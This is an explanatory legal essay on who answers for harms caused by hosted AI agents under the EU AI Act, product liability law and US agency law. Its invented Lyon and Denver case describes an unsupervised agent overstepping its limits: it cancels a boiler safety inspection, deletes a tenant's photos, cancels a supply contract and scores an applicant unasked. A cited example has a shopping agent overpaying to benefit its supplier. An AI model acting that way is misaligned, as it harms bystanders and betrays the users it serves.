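# How law assigns accountability for harms from hosted autonomous AI systems

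## Hosted AI agents and the two ways law makes someone answerable

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. A chatbot can suggest an itinerary for a trip, while an agent can also book it and check that it does not clash with other plans. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, describe an agent as working in a loop. It takes in data, reasons about the data with a language model, acts on other software it is connected to, and adjusts to the results.

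Businesses can buy an agent as a hosted AI service, an AI system that customers use over a network and that runs on servers they do not control. Software has no money and cannot stand trial, so if the agent does damage, the law has to hold people or companies responsible. Legislators can do this by imposing duties on companies in advance, and courts can do it by ordering a company to pay after someone has suffered a loss.

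When Raji and Bashir reviewed the field, the only framework they found specific to agents was Singapore's, from January 2026. Neither the European Union nor the United States had one. An agent therefore falls under rules that legislators and judges made for AI in general, for defective products, or for careless conduct of any kind. Much of the difficulty is in applying those rules to a service that involves several companies.

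### Who stands behind a hosted agent

The chain starts with a general-purpose model, a model able to do many kinds of task, on which others build their own AI systems. The company that trained it sells access over the internet. Another firm builds the agent: it writes the standing instructions, connects the model to tools such as e-mail, calendars and payment systems, and sells the result under its own name. Both firms need computers, which they may own or may rent from a cloud host, the company that supplies the servers and storage on which someone else's AI system runs. Then a business subscribes, connects its own accounts and gives the agent work. At the far end is the person whom the work affects, who may be the business's customer or may never have heard of any of these companies. (EU law sorts the companies into statutory roles, mainly provider and deployer, which do not always match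 their places in the chain.)

A single action can involve several of these parties. Suppose a business tells its agent to rearrange a week of staff travel. The builder's program sends the request to another company's model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model chooses an action, such as cancelling a Tuesday train booking, and returns text that names the tool and what to do with it. The builder's program carries this out through the business's account and sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step. Nobody at any of the companies needs to read these exchanges, and the railway sees only a cancellation from the business's account.

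Even a much simpler system can produce an answer with no obvious author. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help people start and run businesses, falsely told owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the model generated that answer and nobody at City Hall had written it. Agents can also delegate work. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the magazine that one agent may distribute a task across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Responsibility can be hard to trace even with a single agent, as in the travel example, where three companies have a part in each step.

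### What remote running changes

A customer that runs a program on its own computer has a copy, so it can refuse an update, keep the old version, and give the machine to an expert after an accident. A subscriber to a hosted service usually cannot do any of these. The builder can change the agent's instructions overnight for every customer at once, and the model provider can change the underlying model, unless a contract forbids it. Either can monitor what passes through its own systems, within the limits of contract and privacy law, and either can cut off the service.

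EU legislators have acknowledged this continuing control in recitals, the paragraphs of a law's preamble that explain its purpose. Under recital 19 of the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product on the market remains within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can still supply updates. Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, mentions providers "retaining effective control" through, for instance, a platform or a web interface, and suggests that such providers could follow up and report misuse. But that passage concerns only a new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, so it offers little support for a general rule about hosting.

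The customer sees only its own requests, the results, and whatever activity log the builder chooses to show. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a state law on automated decisions about people, partly addresses this problem. From January 2027, a developer must tell businesses that use its system about material updates, which can include changes to model parameters or default settings. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask the business for the system's version number, but the business has to provide it only to the extent that the developer has passed the information on.

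The victim sees the least, perhaps only that an appointment has vanished. Even full access might not be enough, since the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, offers questions that are easier to answer. It advises life science companies to work out who can alter each digital part that safety depends on, who checks how well that part is working, and who decides to repair it. For a hosted agent, the answer will often be a company that the victim has never dealt with.

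### Duties before harm, compensation after it

Duties before harm apply to a company even when nothing has gone wrong. The company may have to classify the risk its system poses, tell people they are dealing with AI, keep records, or arrange human oversight so that a person can understand, monitor, override or stop the system. A public authority enforces these duties and can often act even if nobody has suffered a loss. The AI Act mostly imposes duties of this kind.

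Compensation law applies when someone has suffered a loss and asks a court to make someone else bear it. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* describes the same division in EU law on ordinary goods: the General Product Safety Regulation is meant to keep dangerous products off the market, while the Product Liability Directive governs payment after a defective one has caused damage. A company can break a disclosure duty without hurting anyone, and it may still owe a victim money after meeting every regulatory duty.

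The AI Act does not itself give victims a claim for damages, so they must seek their own remedy under other EU law or national law. Recital 9, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, leaves existing EU rights to compensation "unaffected and fully applicable". The Act adds a right to complain. Under the European Commission's *Recital 170*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can go to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Similarly, Colorado's attorney general enforces the state's new statute, and consumers have no right to sue under it.

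The EU originally had a different plan. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) traces it back to 2017, when the European Parliament pointed to shortcomings in the ordinary liability rules for robots that learn from experience. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill the gaps, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Micallef Grimaud calls the result an inversion, because the EU's approach now centres on compliance in advance and leaves liability to national laws, some of which implement EU directives.

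Duties imposed before any harm occurs sometimes affect liability afterwards. A court deciding whether a product was defective must take the relevant safety requirements into account, so a breach of those requirements can help a victim's claim.

### Strict liability and fault liability

Fault liability is a duty to compensate that arises only if the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally. Strict liability can arise even if the defendant was not careless. In a strict product claim, the victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

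Suppose the maker of a smart oven tests its new software as well as any competent firm would, but misses a flaw that makes the oven overheat and burn the kitchen. In a fault claim, the owner has to prove that the maker was careless, and the good testing may well defeat the claim. In a strict liability claim, good testing alone does not defeat the claim, because the court asks whether the oven was as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect.

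The EU justifies strict liability, in recital 2 of the directive, as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly. Recital 9 nevertheless leaves national claims based on fault or contract in place alongside the strict ones. American states also have both strict and fault liability, mostly in judge-made law.

With a hosted agent, the choice between fault-based and strict liability matters largely because of evidence. To prove carelessness, a victim needs details such as which tests the builder ran or what it had heard about earlier failures, and the companies hold that information. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove defect and causation, and it is not obvious when an agent that did something unexpected counts as defective. Micallef Grimaud, writing about Malta, expects claims under traditional law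 to need complex case-by-case analysis of the malfunction and of who should bear responsibility for it.

### Which instruments bind anyone

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly. Its Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market. An EU directive, such as the Product Liability Directive, needs national legislation to carry it out. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws for that directive by August 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson wrote on 4 December, five days before the deadline. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved by one day the date from which the directive covers products.

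Voluntary standards carry no penalty of their own. The best known are the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Harmonised standards under the AI Act, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are also voluntary, but a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

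US states are legislating on AI in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Over the past year, the federal government has mainly tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, may take a more limited approach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that one of its two sponsors is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill.

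Colorado's new law is not quite settled either. It replaces a broader 2024 AI act, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

| Instrument | Legal force | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Binding; applies directly | Most rules apply; those for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | European Parliament |
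| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding on member states; reaches companies through national law | Covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | European Union |
| EU AI Liability Directive | None | The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 | Micallef Grimaud |
| OECD AI Principles; NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | In use | Raji and Bashir |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Binding state statute | Not yet in application; duties start on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays them | Davis Wright Tremaine |
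| US Executive Order 14365 | Directs federal agencies; not a statute | In effect since December 2025 | Broadband Breakfast |
| US FRONTIER Act | None yet | Bill before Congress, under revision | Lau and colleagues |

### One night in Lyon and Denver

In an invented case, a US firm supplies a general-purpose model. An Irish firm builds a property-management agent on it, runs the agent on a cloud host's servers and launches it in January 2027. A letting agency in Lyon subscribes, connects the agent to its accounts and lets it run overnight.

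One night in March 2027, with nobody watching, the agent does four things.

- It cancels the inspection of a boiler in a rented flat. The boiler leaks carbon monoxide and poisons the tenant, whose losses come to 60,000 euros.
- It deletes the same tenant's private photographs. Restoring them costs 2,000 euros.
- It cancels a shop's supply contract. The shop loses 40,000 euros of income, with no injury to anyone and no damage to its property.
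- It gives a rental applicant a score and rejects the application because of it.

Nobody at the agency ordered any of these acts. The tenant, the shop's owner and the applicant have no contract with the Irish firm, the US firm or the cloud host.

A letting agency in Denver subscribes to the same agent. It has the same night, with the same four acts and the same losses.

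## Provider, deployer, host and user: who answers for what an agent does

The AI Act assigns statutory roles to some of the companies behind the agent in Lyon and Denver, and these roles determine who owes duties before anything goes wrong. Compensation depends on private law, where a court first has to decide whose act it was when the agent cancelled the boiler inspection. Treating something that software did as the act of a person or company is called attribution. A company may have heavy duties as a provider under the Act and still not have to pay for a particular loss.

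### Provider and deployer

A company is a provider under Article 3 of the AI Act (reproduced by Osborne Clarke as amended in July 2026) if it develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether free or for payment. A firm that outsources all the programming is therefore still the provider if it sells the agent as its own. The definition also covers putting an AI system into service for one's own use, so a business that builds an agent only for its own staff is a provider too.

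A deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed landlord who has an agent chase late rent is a deployer, but a tenant who uses the same agent to plan a holiday is not. Article 3 does not define "authority", which could make the definition hard to apply to hosted agents. The letting agency in Lyon cannot see the model or the builder's instructions, but it decided to subscribe, chose which accounts to connect and can disconnect them. That probably makes it a deployer, because the definition requires only authority over the system's use.

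One company can be both provider and deployer, as the Lyon agency would be if it had built its own agent on the US firm's model. A French reseller that brings a US company's agent to the EU market under the US company's name is an importer, and a company further down the chain that passes it on is a distributor.

### Companies outside the Union

The Act can apply regardless of where the servers are. Article 2 covers providers that supply the EU market from anywhere in the world, deployers established or located in the EU, and providers and deployers in other countries if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

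The US firm in the example falls under the Act if it offers its model on the EU market, as its sale to an Irish company suggests. The Act doesn't cover the Denver agency as long as it lets flats only in Colorado. If the agency scored applicants for a flat in Lyon, the Act would apply even if all its staff worked in Denver, because it would be using the score for a decision in France.

Officials can do little to enforce the law against a foreign company they cannot find, so Article 22 of the EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative inside it before offering a high-risk system there. Authorities can deal with this representative instead of the provider, and the representative must keep the main compliance documents for ten years. The mandate covers documents, logs and cooperation with the authorities, but not compensation.

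### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) moves the provider's duties to a customer, reseller or other third party in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies can still agree by contract that someone else will carry out the duties.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards. A modification is substantial if the original provider's conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.
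- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But it does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of service might be enough, so many providers will presumably include one.

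All three rules depend on something a person or company does, so the rental score in Lyon is a hard case. Suppose the Irish firm sold its agent for diaries and repairs only, and the agent began to score applicants without being asked. The agency did not change the intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The agent cannot have changed it either, because software is not a "third party" in the sense of Article 25. On a literal reading, the Irish firm remains the provider of a system whose intended purpose never included scoring. An authority might argue that the agency adopted the new purpose if it noticed the scores and went on using them, but that argument does not cover scores the agent produced before the agency noticed.

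The question would not arise in March 2027 in any case, because Article 25 belongs to the rules on high-risk systems, which take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

### The company that supplies only servers

Under the Act, "operator" means a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. Cloud hosts are not on the list. A company that only rents out machines has none of these roles. It has not developed the agent, does not sell it under its own name and does not use it for its own business.

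Many cloud companies do more than host other companies' systems. A cloud company that sells its own general-purpose model is also the provider of that model. If it runs an online marketplace for other companies' agents, it may be a distributor, which is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market.

Article 25(4) might also cover a company that only rents out servers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for use in the system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Renting out servers is a service, so the wording can cover the host. But the paragraph's aim fits a model supplier much better, because a provider can hardly assess its own system without information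 about the model inside it.

The Act also does not change the liability rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Under certain conditions, those rules protect hosting companies from liability for information their customers store. Legislators wrote them with content such as posts and videos in mind, and it is much less clear how they apply when a program on the host's machines deletes a stranger's photographs.

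Recital 12 of Regulation 2026/1744 shows how legislators can divide responsibility according to control. It explains the European Union's new ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. A provider can be in breach if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer is in breach only if it uses the system for that purpose, so accidental generation does not count against it. What corrective steps are reasonable for a provider depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. The recital also mentions providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface, but this does not change the host's position because it concerns only providers. A similar rule for agents would expect more of a builder that runs the service itself than of one that has given the software away,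 but the legislators have not written one.

### Developers and users in American states

Colorado's new statute sets separate duties for developers and for the businesses that use their systems, much as the EU does. It covers only automated decisions about people, so in Denver it could apply to the rental applicant's score but would not cover the boiler, the photographs or the supply contract.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, takes a different approach. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, whether or not the defendant put a name on the product. It covers private people who use an agent at home as well as businesses. A company that modifies a system is included however small the modification and however harmless the system's normal use. These categories can be so broad because the statute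 attaches no duties to them and only removes one defence, as explained below.

### Why American law treats a program as an instrument

Judges have long had rules for work that one person does for another. The best-known summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not a statute but which American courts often follow. Under section 1.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

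A program fails this test because it is not a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists who qualifies as one: individuals, organisations with legal capacity, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. An earlier version of the article (2025) quotes the Restatement's comment on software, which describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment begins with "at present", which leaves room for the position to change.

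Treating an AI agent as an instrument makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility for the agent's actions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability usually argue either that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. Neither argument fits software that the law treats as an instrument. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, concludes that a company cannot claim its AI agent went off "on a frolic of its own", because in law the agent is just the company's tool.

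The same classification can also hurt the victim, which the law firm's article does not mention. An employer generally pays for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was not careless. No such general rule exists for tools. If a letting agent's clerk carelessly cancels a boiler inspection, the tenant can sue the employer for the clerk's carelessness. If a program cancels it, the tenant has to show that some company was careless, because a program cannot be, or find a rule of strict liability. The instrument theory therefore determines whose act the cancellation was, but not whether anyone has to compensate the tenant.

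When software replaces a human agent, the user and outsiders also lose someone from whom they could recover money. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an agent who may spend up to 100 dollars on a delivery and spends 150. A human agent would owe the principal the extra 50 dollars. An outsider who loses money because a human agent lacked authority can also sue that agent. An AI agent has no money, so the user or the outsider bears the loss unless a company in the chain has to cover it.

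It is also unclear whose instrument a hosted agent is. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on AI agents and agency law, contrasts the simple human case of one principal and one agent with an AI agent that has a model trainer, a model host, an agent developer and a user behind it. Their instructions can conflict. Riedl and Desai cite OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, under which its models should follow the platform's instructions before the developer's, and the developer's before the user's. They imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at 425 and 450 dollars and buys the more expensive one because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. It would be odd to call the program the customer's instrument when it was serving its supplier.

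Courts have nevertheless started with the user. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which a federal appeals court decided in August 2026, Amazon objected to an AI-powered browser that visited its website for customers. On the claims under two computer-crime statutes, the court treated the human user as the person who accessed Amazon and the browser as the tool, according to internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*. Shopping through a browser is quite different from what happened that night in Lyon, when the agent chose its own tasks while its user slept.

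Scholars disagree about how much of agency law to borrow. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying it directly because AI agents are "fundamentally software". They would use it as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, for example by limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other software. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, do treat AI systems as agents, though not as persons, and attribute the systems' conduct to identifiable human principals. They argue this is possible because courts routinely infer intent, or impute it to someone who may not have had it.

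### Contracts that an agent makes

The question is easier in contract law. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute on electronic dealings. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, although such a program is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. As Dickinson Wright explains, a contract made by an electronic agent can bind the person who uses it even if no human reviewed the contract. If the Denver agency's AI agent orders a new boiler, the agency is probably bound by the purchase.

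This protects the seller, who sees only an order from the agency's account. Human agents can bind their principals in a similar way through apparent authority. If a company gives someone a senior title and business card, an outsider may rely on that person's authority to sign, even if the company had privately told the person not to sign anything.

The customer may still be able to undo a bad purchase, since Riedl and Desai note that a bank or card company can often reverse a payment if the customer believes the agent went beyond its instructions. A reversal helps in a real case they mention, in which an AI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. It does little for the shop, because the shop lost a contract and never made a payment.

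The AI Act has no rule on who is bound by the contract when an agent accepts an offer. For the agency in Lyon, national contract law still governs that question.

### Two cases: Air Canada and Workday

Lawyers cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) more often than any other case to argue that a company cannot blame its software. The airline's website chatbot had told a customer that he could get a lower fare than Air Canada's policy allowed. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

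The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose rulings do not bind courts elsewhere, although Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The claimant was also the airline's customer, whereas the tenant in Lyon is not a customer of either the Irish firm or the US firm.

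Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant sued the company for discrimination, and a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent". The word has its ordinary legal meaning here and refers to Workday, a company with legal capacity and money, not to its program. If the theory succeeds, a supplier that takes over part of an employer's decision could be liable to people with whom it has no contract.

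The court's ruling lets the claim against Workday go forward. It does not find that Workday discriminated against anyone, and Dickinson Wright still described the case in November 2026 as one that the court had allowed to proceed. The case also concerns employment, so a rejected rental applicant in Denver would have to persuade a court that housing law reaches a landlord's software supplier in the same way.

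Suppliers are trying to shift the cost to their customers by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can decide whether the supplier or its customer ultimately bears a loss, but it doesn't stop the tenant from suing the supplier, because the tenant never agreed to it.

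### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316 puts the lesson of *Moffatt* into statute. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the US law firm Baker Botts. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gives examples of AI errors, such as a self-driving car, a medical diagnostic tool or a home security system failing in an unusual situation.

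The statute leaves every other defence in place. It expressly preserves evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that some other person or entity was partly at fault. If the boiler had leaked in a flat in California, the Irish firm could not simply argue that the agent had decided to cancel the inspection by itself. It could still argue that:

- the boiler would have leaked before the date of the inspection anyway;
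- nobody could have expected an agent that manages diaries to cancel a safety check;
- the letting agency was at fault, because it gave the agent access to the inspection calendar without any limits.

The second argument, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, comes close to the one the statute forbids, that the agent did it by itself. Both may rest on the same evidence, and courts will have to decide how to tell them apart. When several companies are defendants, they are likely to use the third argument often, since each can blame another. They cannot assign a share of the blame to the software, because only a person or entity can be at comparative fault.

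AB 316 creates no new claim. The tenant would still have to prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the claim requires.

### Does every act of an agent trace back to a human choice?

A statute like AB 316 makes sense only if there is always somebody else to hold responsible. Hilbert (2026) argues that there is in the PNAS article *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*.

1. No machine learning system can learn until a person has given it an objective, such as predicting the next word or earning a high score. Even in "unsupervised" learning, a researcher picks the goal.
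2. People go on making choices after that. Hilbert counts five layers: setting the objective (layer 0), training (layer 1), deployment (layer 2), use (layer 3) and supervision once the system is running (layer 4).
3. An identifiable person or company makes the choices at each layer.
4. Liability does not require that anyone intended the particular harm. It is enough that someone's deliberate choices made that kind of harm a foreseeable risk.
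5. So every output traces back to human choices, and a court can grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how much it could foresee.

Hilbert illustrates the fourth step with dice. The maker of a six-sided die chooses the possible numbers and how likely each one is, but not which one comes up. If a rare run of rolls would cause damage, the maker has to answer for selling such a die, although a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. Hilbert calls a language model a die with astronomically many sides. To divide responsibility, a court would ask three familiar questions about the party at each layer: whether the conduct was that party's, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how large that party's share should be.

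The method gives sensible results in the boiler case. The US firm chose the model's objective and training data, which are only remotely connected to gas safety. The Irish firm decided that the agent could cancel appointments without asking anyone. The agency connected the calendar and left the agent running overnight. The Irish firm's decision seems closest to the harm, so a court could reasonably start there.

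However, the first step contributes little to this result. Somebody chose next-word prediction as a training objective, but that choice is equally remote from everything the agent has done, good or bad. The result depends almost entirely on foreseeability, which judges relied on long before machine learning. The article also overstates the case law. It reports that the defendant in *Mobley* was held liable, although the court had only let the claim proceed. Hilbert discloses having given expert testimony in litigation about social media algorithms and AI.

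The most serious objection concerns delegation, since an agent can hand parts of a task to other agents, which can do the same in turn. Under the Restatement's rules for human agents, which Kolt describes, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, so someone can be held responsible at each step. An AI agent cannot be responsible to anyone, and it is not clear what it would mean for one to hold a reasonable belief. Kolt doubts that conventional agency law can offer a comprehensive solution.

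*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) disputes the fourth step of the argument. It argues that courts can usually allocate responsibility if either the user has firm control over what the system does or the developer can foresee its uses and harms. With a fully autonomous system, for example, courts can consider only what the manufacturer could foresee. The paper argues that what it calls "fluid agency" undermines both tests, because it weakens the link between a particular action and a human decision and produces behaviour that the manufacturer can hardly foresee. Percy and Garcez add another reason to doubt foresight, which is that developers revise their leading models without a published schedule, and even they have only a weak understanding of what the new versions can do. An article on AIhub argues more broadly that the ordinary method of finding fault assumes human actors, sequential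 decisions, and causes that an investigator can understand.

In Hilbert's view, the chain gets longer when AI systems direct other AI systems, but it does not break. It would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that did not derive from any earlier human input, which no existing system can do. Hilbert also concedes that if one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, a victim will struggle to prove how much each contributed, and the evidence may be inside a model that the victim cannot examine.

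How much delegation matters probably depends on how many companies are involved, not how many agents. If the Irish firm's agent splits a job among a thousand copies of itself, every copy runs in the Irish firm's service and on the Lyon agency's account. The record may be messy, but only those two companies are involved. If the agent instead engages another company's scheduling agent, which engages a third company's agent to contact the gas engineer, the job involves companies that the agency did not choose and may never have heard of. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that it could not have foreseen the result.

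Hilbert's argument is a good answer to a defendant who blames the software, since some person's choices always lie behind what the software did. It is much less help to a victim who has to pick a defendant and prove a case, because several companies can each contribute a little to the harm without a court finding any of them careless.

### The parties in Lyon and Denver

The table lists each party's roles in the invented case, assuming that the cloud host supplies only servers and storage and that the Denver agency's work is not used in the EU.

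| Party | Role under the AI Act | Position in private law | Hilbert's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model firm | Provider of a general-purpose model | Supplier of a part of the agent; no contract with the victims | 0 and 1 |
| Irish firm | Provider of the AI system | Builds and runs the agent; may share responsibility for its acts with the agency | 2, and 4 if it monitors the service |
| Cloud host | None | Supplies the machines; a claim against it would need some further involvement | None |
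| Lyon agency | Deployer | Uses the agent; French law decides whether the agent's acts count as its own | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Denver agency | None; it is a business user under Colorado's statute for the rental score | The agent is its instrument under the Restatement | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Tenant, shop owner and applicant | No duties; those in Lyon are affected persons | Possible claimants | None |

Both the old and new meanings of "agent" could apply in the shop's case. Suppose the shop's owner in Denver had hired the letting agency to run the premises. The agency, being a company, would be the shop's legal agent, and the software would be the agency's instrument. If the supplier had good reason to think that the agency could cancel on the shop's behalf, the cancellation might bind the shop, which would have to seek its 40,000 euros from the agency. If the shop had never dealt with the agency, the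 cancellation would probably not bind it. The owner could then hold the supplier to the contract, provided someone noticed the cancellation before the supplier sold the goods elsewhere.

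## How AI systems are sorted by risk

How much the AI Act requires of the Irish firm as provider and the Lyon agency as deployer depends mostly on the agent's risk class. The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market. A market surveillance authority can later disagree, and can fine a provider that chose a lower class to avoid stricter rules.

### The four tiers

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides the Act's rules for AI systems into four tiers:

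- Article 5 bans some practices outright, including manipulative techniques, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).
- High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers and deployers have the fullest set of duties.
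- Systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots and image generators, bring duties to inform people or to mark what the system produces.
- All other systems count as minimal risk. The Act asks little of the companies behind them beyond supporting the AI literacy of their staff.

The tier depends on what a system is for. A recipe assistant, a recruitment tool and an illegal social scoring system can all use the same language model but fall into different tiers. A system can also be in two tiers at once. For example, a chatbot that assesses job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are dealing with AI.

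### Safety components of products

Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk tier. The first, in Article 6(1), comes from product safety law. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

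The European Union tightened both conditions in July 2026. Under a new paragraph 1a, software that only provides convenience, automation or service efficiency is no longer a safety component. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, a third-party assessment doesn't count if the product needs it only for a reason other than health and safety, such as possible radio interference.

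The agent in the cancelled boiler inspection managed diaries, which looks like automation under paragraph 1a, but its failure led to a tenant's poisoning, which points to paragraph 1b. Article 6(1) still requires a safety component of a product, and the agent is not part of the boiler. The agency bought it separately to run an office. If the boiler's maker had built in AI that shuts off the burner when it detects carbon monoxide, that AI would be a safety component. The agency's agent probably is not one, so the work that led to the worst injury of the night is probably not high-risk under the Act.

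The July amendments also removed machinery from this route. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The uses listed in Annex III

The second route, in Article 6(2), covers particular uses of AI, which Annex III groups into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is covered only if its purpose includes one of the specific uses listed under these areas, such as selecting job applicants or prioritising emergency calls. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it, and it includes nothing similar to deleting a stranger's photographs or cancelling a shop's supply contract.

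Private letting has no entry of its own, and the nearest is point 5(b), on systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. If a public authority uses AI to allocate social housing, point 5(a), on public benefits, applies.

The most detailed guide to these entries is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May. In it, the Commission counts housing as an essential private service and would treat a credit score that determines access to housing as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission's website appears to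 have had only the draft in early December.

### The exception for minor tasks

A provider can sometimes keep a system out of the high-risk tier even though its use is on the list. Article 6(3) allows this if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text or finding duplicates.
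- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a report.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions after a person has made an assessment, and does not replace or influence that assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or linking files.

The provider must document why the exception applies and register the system in an EU database.

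In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age qualifies for the exception, but one that answers the officer's legal questions about that applicant's eligibility does not, even though the officer makes the final decision.

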